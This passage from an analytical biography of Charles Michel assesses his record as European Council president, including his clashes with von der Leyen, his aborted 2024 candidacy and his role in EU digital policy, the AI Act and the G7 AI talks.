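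In September 2023, however, Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh by force, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. Michel condemned the attack and said that Russia, which had peacekeepers there, had betrayed the Armenian people. Aliyev then declined to attend a planned meeting with Michel and others in Granada. Armenia and Azerbaijan later finished the text of a peace treaty in direct talks and initialled it in Washington in August 2025. Michel's meetings had helped establish the principle of mutual recognition, but they did not prevent the offensive or protect Nagorno-Karabakh's residents.

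### Ankara and the rivalry with von der Leyen

On 6 April 2021 Michel and von der Leyen visited the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, in Ankara. The room had only two grand chairs. Erdoğan and Michel took them, and von der Leyen, visibly surprised, sat on a sofa. She later said this happened because she was a woman. Andrew Duff, a former member of the European Parliament, called the scene a "grisly spectacle" and argued that the Commission president could also do Michel's job.

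Michel expressed regret at the time, but in 2026 he told The Brussels Times only that "the protocol was perfectly respected" and that the Commission had used the incident to grab more power. He has a point about protocol, since many countries receive the president of the European Council as a head of state and rank the Commission president below him. But this does not answer the main criticism, that he stayed seated when he saw a colleague had no chair.

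The two had worked well together at first, but the magazine says relations soured at the July 2020 summit. It also reports that their offices once sent Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, separate invitations to the same meeting, and that Michel's chief of staff quit over the affair. Michel blames von der Leyen for the lack of coordination. He says he proposed regular in-person meetings on international affairs and that she "systematically refused".

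The treaty made some friction likely because it has both presidents represent the EU abroad without clearly dividing that role between them. But Van Rompuy had worked under the same treaty and held weekly breakfasts with the Commission president at the time, so the breakdown was also partly due to the two people involved.

In the clearest public exchange, in October 2023, Michel told the German magazine Der Spiegel that von der Leyen was intruding on areas reserved for national governments, and gave her migration deal with Tunisia as an example. He also said that Commission drafts of the sanctions on Russia would have been "disastrous" if the Council's team had not rewritten them. Brussels Signal reported that Podestà called his statements "partially inaccurate". She said the Commission could sign agreements with other countries if they were not legally binding, that it had kept the governments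 informed and that several leaders had praised the deal.

Michel's complaint was legally stronger than this reply suggests. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding text with Switzerland because the Commission had not first obtained approval from the Council of the EU.

He had a weaker case in June 2024, when he accused the Commission of ignoring a treaty duty to be "impartial". The Good Lobby's *Must the Commission President be impartial as argued by Charles Michel* (2024) objected that the Treaty on European Union does not mention impartiality and instead requires the Commission to promote the EU's general interest. The treaty does require the Commission to be independent, which is probably the closest it comes to what Michel meant.

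Michel's account of the pandemic also needs some correction. He says he spent days fighting the Commission and some governments that wanted to develop vaccines in a small group rather than with all 27 countries. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had such a group in June 2020, but the Commission was not part of it and then took over purchasing for the whole EU. Michel may well have pressed for an EU-wide approach in private, but the public record does not show that the Commission was the main obstacle.

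### Summits, travel and the 2024 candidacy

Diplomats complained throughout his term about how he ran meetings. The Brussels Times' *Mixed feelings as Charles Michel is quietly re-elected Council President* (2022) reported that when the leaders re-elected him, some diplomats anonymously told the newspaper De Morgen that his style was typically Belgian, with everything delayed until the last minute and then settled late at night. IP Quarterly's *Brussels Briefing* later contrasted Van Rompuy's "quiet efficacy" with Michel's "ineffective bluster" and suggested that Michel's successor, António Costa, was following Van Rompuy's example.

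Critics also thought that Michel travelled too much and prepared too little for summits, and newspapers attacked the cost of his chartered flights. His general reply to such complaints is "There is gossip. And there is substance." He rejects the idea that the president merely sends out invitations, and describes the European Council as the guardian of a unity that must be fought for. The treaty makes representing the EU abroad part of the president's job, which justifies travelling, but not necessarily the cost of a particular trip or the time spent on it instead of on the next summit.

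His plan to stand for the European Parliament did him more damage. In early January 2024 he announced that he would lead the MR's list in the June election. If he won a seat, he would leave in July, more than four months before the end of his term. The European Council has no vice-president. Drachenberg explains that, under its rules, the leader of the country holding the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU stands in until the leaders elect a successor. Hungary took over that presidency on 1 July 2024, so Orbán, who had used his veto against aid for Ukraine, might have chaired the summits.

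Michel argued in his defence that the leaders had to fill the top posts that summer anyway and could choose his successor in time. They might have managed this, but they would have been under pressure to decide quickly. On 26 January he withdrew, saying that the reactions and personal attacks were distracting from his work. His candidacy was a misjudgment, because it created a risk for the institution he chaired and offered little in return beyond the candidacy itself. He served until 30 November 2024.

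### Activity since December 2024

Michel now runs the Charles Michel Office, a consultancy in Brussels that offers political and legal advice, arbitration support and private diplomacy. He is also a visiting professor at the College of Europe, which trains many future EU officials, and a distinguished professor at the China Europe International Business School.

In 2026 he often criticized leaders who were still in office. In a January interview, he said that Rutte, by then secretary general of NATO, should stop being an "American agent" and defend the alliance's unity against President Donald Trump's threats over Greenland (Jones, 2026). In the same interview, he said that Ukraine could join the EU by 2027 and proposed Costa as a European envoy to the peace talks. In April he told Euronews (2026), more bluntly than he usually had as president, that some EU leaders had been "hiding behind"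 Orbán, and he called for a fight against the abuse of vetoes.

His sharpest attack on von der Leyen also came that spring, in his interview with The Brussels Times. He accused her of "super authoritarian governance" in which commissioners "have absolutely no role anymore", and said the Commission was taking control of defence and foreign representation in breach of the treaty. He also said she had done nothing on the single market and financial markets. This last charge goes too far, because the Commission published strategies for both in 2025, although much of the legislation still had to follow. His description of how she runs the Commission is harder to dismiss, since he watched her work for five years, though as her rival.

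Michel also defended his record in the interview. He said that the Commission had mocked him for predicting a different relationship with the United States, and that it had "wasted months" in the energy crisis. He said several times, "I was right when others were wrong." Trump's second term has borne out his prediction about the United States.

Michel repeated his criticism of von der Leyen in September 2026, around her annual State of the Union speech. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Eski AB Konseyi Başkanı Michel, von der Leyen'in zorluklarla başa çıkamadığını söyledi* (2026), he told the broadcaster RTL that she was not up to the challenges facing the EU, put too much energy into superficial communication and had responded weakly to the trade deal that Trump imposed. He also told RTL that he had no personal quarrel with her and that many people shared his view. The next day, in Euronews'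 *'Lack of focus'* (2026), he criticised her for "very slow" progress.

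## Digital policy and artificial intelligence in his European mandate

Michel regarded the digital transition and climate policy as the EU's two great tasks. He had no power over legislation, so he pursued the digital transition through the European Council's agenda and conclusions and his own speeches.

### From summit conclusions to law

Digital policy goals normally go from the European Council's conclusions to a Commission proposal. The proposal becomes law once ministers and the European Parliament agree on a text. In *Elements For A Doctrine*, an interview published by geopolitique.eu in 2021, Michel called the European Council a "point of entry" to European politics. He gave the example of climate policy, where the leaders set the 2050 deadline for climate neutrality and the Commission then worked out how to meet it.

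The best example of digital policy from his term is the summit of 1 and 2 October 2020. In its conclusions, the European Council (2020) made strategic autonomy in an open economy a key objective of the EU. The leaders wrote that to be "digitally sovereign", the EU had to complete its digital single market, set its own rules, make its own technology choices and build its own infrastructure. Foreign companies would remain welcome if they followed European rules.

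The leaders also asked for a plan called the Digital Compass, with targets for 2030 and a system for monitoring them, and for a secure digital identity that people could use with public services and companies across the EU. On artificial intelligence, they asked the Commission for ways to raise public and private investment, for closer links between research centres, and for "a clear, objective definition of high-risk" systems. The Commission was preparing a law that would put the heaviest duties on high-risk AI, so the definition would determine which companies had to meet them.

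| Aim in the October 2020 conclusions | Commission's step | Law |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% of the main recovery fund for digital projects | Von der Leyen announced a 20% share in September 2020 | Recovery fund regulation, 2021 |
| Digital Compass by March 2021 | Plan, March 2021 | Digital Decade programme, 2022 |
| Digital identity proposal by mid-2021 | Proposal, June 2021 | Digital identity regulation, 2024 |
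| Definition of high-risk AI | AI Act proposal, April 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |

The leaders applied the 20% digital share only to the main recovery fund, so it was smaller than Michel had made it sound. In a speech that week he mentioned the €1.8 trillion budget and recovery package, said that 30% of it would go to climate projects, and added that the leaders would probably reserve 20% of "the financial means" for digital ones. The recovery fund had €672.5 billion available in grants and loans, so its digital share was about €135 billion. A fifth of the whole package would have been €360 billion. The leaders expected some money from the ordinary budget to serve the same aims, but they set no percentage for it.

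Most of these ideas did not start with Michel or the summit. The Commission had set out its plan for rules on high-risk AI in February 2020. In her annual speech to the Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen had called for digital goals for 2030, promised a European digital identity and announced the 20% share. The draft conclusions the leaders discussed were dated 21 September, according to Agence Europe's *Single market, industrial policy and 'digital compass' on agenda of EU27*. After the summit, Michel thanked the Commission, in French, for its "remarkable" work with the member states (*Remarks by President Charles Michel after the Special European Council meeting*, 2020). His own part was to make time for the subject on a crowded agenda and get 27 leaders to agree on a text, which gave the Commission political backing and deadlines for work it had largely begun.

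The leaders could not enforce those deadlines. They also wanted a European health data space, a system for sharing medical data across borders, by the end of 2021. The Commission did not propose one until May 2022, and the law took effect in March 2025.

### The case for digital sovereignty

Michel set out his reasoning in three speeches. He gave the first, *The Digital in a fractious world*, at a forum that the Financial Times and the telecoms association ETNO held just before the October 2020 summit. The second was in February 2021 at Masters of Digital, the annual conference of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE. The third was in Tallinn on 7 September 2021, according to Mangin's *Charles Michel and Valdis Dombrovskis highlight EU's digital priorities in Tallinn*.

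*Digital sovereignty is central to European strategic autonomy* (2021), Michel's Masters of Digital speech, gives the fullest version of the argument. He defined strategic autonomy as the ability to make choices. He considered interdependence natural and even desirable, but over-dependence dangerous, and the pandemic had exposed Europe's over-dependence on others for face masks, microprocessors and telecoms equipment. Strategic autonomy required digital sovereignty, he argued, because Europe could not choose freely in other fields if it relied on others for the chips and networks its whole economy depended on. He insisted that this was not protectionism and that Europe neither could nor should make everything itself.

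Michel also thought Europe had a second chance in the digital economy. Companies from elsewhere had won the first round, which was built on consumers' personal data and cloud computing. He expected the next to depend on industrial data, of which Europe has a great deal, and on edge computing, which processes data close to the machine that produces it. At the ETNO forum he borrowed this point from Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, who argued that the big consumer platforms were not ready to meet the needs of industry.

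Michel placed Europe between an American model of "business above all" and a Chinese model of state control. He told the forum that data protection and "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI would give companies a global competitive edge rather than hold them back. Customers would pay for systems they could trust, and he imagined a "Stored in Europe" brand for cloud services. The EU's large market would also lead companies elsewhere to adopt its standards, which is known as the "Brussels effect". He cited GSM, the mobile phone standard that Europe developed and much of the world adopted.

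GSM is a weaker precedent than Michel suggested. It was a technical standard, and European manufacturers such as Nokia and Ericsson were ready to sell equipment that used it. A law on AI can set conditions for entering the European market without producing any European supplier. Michel partly conceded this in February 2021, when he said Europe was good at regulating but "that's not enough". He wanted investment in data storage, supercomputers, 5G, satellite connections and chips, and he wanted Europe's share of world chip production to rise from 10% to 20%.

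Michel's most specific objection to a use of AI concerned insurance. He said at the forum that using health data for research made sense, but that it was "not acceptable" for insurers to apply AI to people's individual data to select clients and optimise profits. In February he added that citizens would not accept "secret algorithms" guiding their choices.

In Tallinn, Michel extended the argument to foreign policy. In *EU's Digital Revolution*, the text of that speech, he warned that some powers were building digital and physical networks abroad to create "deep dependencies", and wanted the EU to offer partner countries "trusted connectivity" instead. He also credited Breton, in February for the idea of the satellite network and in Tallinn for driving the alliance on microprocessors.

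### The chip target and the competitive edge

The EU is far from the 20% share of the world chip market that Michel called for. The Commission included the target in the Digital Compass and then in the European Chips Act of 2023, which was meant to mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment by 2030. Because the Commission expected the world market to double over the decade, doubling Europe's share would have meant roughly quadrupling its production. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors called the target very unlikely to be met, citing the Commission's own forecast that the share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. Three months later Intel cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg, the largest project the EU had been counting on. Michel could not deliver the target himself, since the money came mainly from national governments and companies, but he had presented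 it as a realistic goal.

The competitive edge is harder to measure, but the evidence so far is unfavourable. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. In late 2026 American companies still made the strongest models, and Chinese companies made the best ones that anyone can download. European rules may not have caused the gap, because American companies also had far more capital and computing power. It is also unclear whether customers will pay more for trustworthy AI in fields such as medicine or manufacturing. But the Commission itself now treats some of the rules as a burden. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, saying this would help European competitiveness.

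### The AI Act

Michel had no formal role in the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. Five months later, in Tallinn, Michel listed it among the bills that the Council of the EU and the Parliament were discussing, and said EU leaders would give this work "fresh impetus" at their October meeting. The Council of the EU settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament did so in June 2023. The two reached a provisional agreement in December 2023.

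The hardest dispute in those last negotiations concerned foundation models, large AI systems that companies can adapt to many tasks. Neither the leaders in October 2020 nor the Commission in its original proposal had mentioned them. According to Silicon UK's *EU Countries Endorse AI Act, Due Next Month*, France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave the models to self-regulation so that European companies would not fall behind, while the Parliament thought them too important for that. The final law includes binding duties for the models' developers. Germany accepted it in January 2024, after the liberal FDP, a party in its coalition, dropped its objections to red tape.

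*Recital (5)*, an online copy of part of the act, reproduces a footnote citing the page of the October 2020 conclusions on which the leaders said the EU should lead in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. The act also defines high-risk AI, as the leaders had requested. It treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or when companies or authorities use it for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. But the Commission had been working on this approach before the summit, so the footnote is better evidence that the leaders supported the approach than that they shaped its content.

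The law partly matched Michel's position on insurance. The Commission's proposal had not listed insurance as high-risk, but the ministers added it during the negotiations. The final act covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Michel had called such uses unacceptable, but the law allows them under strict conditions. Nothing in the public record connects the change to his speech.

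Michel's younger brother Mathieu, Belgium's state secretary for digitisation, had a role in the EU's AI Act that Michel himself did not. Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, and the Belgian news agency Belga reported that Mathieu Michel had to steer the approval procedure on its behalf. The Parliament voted for the law in March, and the ministers adopted it unanimously on 21 May. According to Belga's *EU's AI Act gets green light*, Mathieu Michel said they had balanced the use of a rapidly changing technology against citizens' fundamental rights. He mostly had to complete the process, because negotiators had struck the main deal in December 2023, under Spain's presidency.

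Press reports made the brothers easy to confuse. Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mistakenly credited the Act's adoption to the institution that Charles Michel chaired, then quoted Mathieu Michel. Silicon UK made the same mistake, and Clym's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act officially passed* (2024) named the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation outside the EU.

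The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, while Charles Michel was still in office, but its rules began to apply only after he left. The first bans, on practices such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

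### The G7 Hiroshima AI Process

Michel was closer to the international talks on AI that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, began in 2023. The EU also takes part in the G7, and Michel and the Commission president represented it at the Hiroshima summit of 19–21 May. In their communiqué, the G7 leaders promised to advance discussions on AI governance "in line with our shared democratic values" (G7, 2023). They also gave their ministers until the end of the year to set up a forum on generative AI to discuss subjects including copyright and disinformation, according to Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders 'take stock' of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*.

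At the summit, von der Leyen spoke for the EU on AI, saying that systems should be "accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory, regardless of their origin". Michel's reported remarks there were about other subjects. Reuters' *EU's Michel calls for 'stable and constructive' cooperation with China* (2023) covered his comments on trade and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's account of Michel's meeting with Justin Trudeau lists Haiti and the talks between Armenia and Azerbaijan. In July, Michel received the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, that year's G7 chair, in Brussels. *Press remarks by President Charles Michel following the EU-Japan summit* (2023) covers supply chains, hydrogen and cyber security, but not AI.

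On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders endorsed eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct, both voluntary, for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under these texts, the organisations should look for risks and vulnerabilities, report incidents, invest in security and help users identify AI-generated content. In their statement, the G7 leaders credited the progress to the ministers and named no individual leader.

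It is therefore unclear whether Michel signed the statement. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) describes von der Leyen as "among those who subscribed" to it, a phrase that neither includes nor excludes him. In his July remarks, Michel counted himself as a member of the group, speaking of "we, the G7 leaders". He may well have endorsed the text in that capacity, but there is no sign that he negotiated or shaped it.

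### AI in his speeches to the United Nations

Michel spoke about AI more darkly at the UN than he had to technology companies. In *Rétablissons la confiance*, his speech to the General Assembly on 21 September 2023, he said in a single sentence on the subject that AI, especially in the military field, was becoming an arena of geopolitical competition, like the frantic race for nuclear weapons in the previous century. He used AI as his example when warning of a world in which every country had to choose between two camps.

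He returned to the theme on 26 September 2024, two months before leaving office. According to *"A Third World War is possible", says Charles Michel*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, he called data and AI "instruments of power, and even of economic and political subjugation and dominance". He said they were now also weapons of war, and that the world needed to manage this progress together. He backed the work of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who had set up an advisory body on AI the year before.

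These warnings concern what states might do with AI. Michel said nothing in his 2023 speech about losing control of AI, but other speakers in that year's debate did. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, raised the possibility that self-taught machines could eventually control humans. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said that the most advanced systems might not share human objectives and that even their makers could not fully explain or predict them.

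The European rules of Michel's term did not address the danger he described in military AI. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, and the G7 code is voluntary and directed at developers. Michel called for global management of military AI but did not propose a treaty, a limit or an institution. He had been more specific about pandemics, for which he and the head of the World Health Organization had promoted a binding international agreement since 2020.

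### The visa ban on Thierry Breton

In December 2025 the Trump administration challenged Europe's authority to set digital rules for American companies by imposing a visa ban on Breton. He had been the main enforcer of the Commission's rules for online platforms before leaving in 2024. The Commission and the French government condemned the ban (Armangau and Tadeo, *Europe defends its digital rules after Trump administration targets Breton*, 2025).

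Breton thought the response inadequate, calling the institutions in Brussels "very weak, too weak" in Bloomberg's *Former EU Official Hit With US Visa Ban* (2025). The Commission later granted him legal and financial assistance. The Parliament welcomed this and asked the Commission to press Washington to lift the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament blasts US over visa ban on former Commissioner Breton*.

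Michel called Breton a friend in his speeches and relied on his ideas about data and satellites. In September 2026, Michel criticised von der Leyen over the EU's dealings with Washington. He accused her of following the United States "blindly", according to Euronews' *Michel acusa a Von der Leyen de ser "muy lenta"* (2026).
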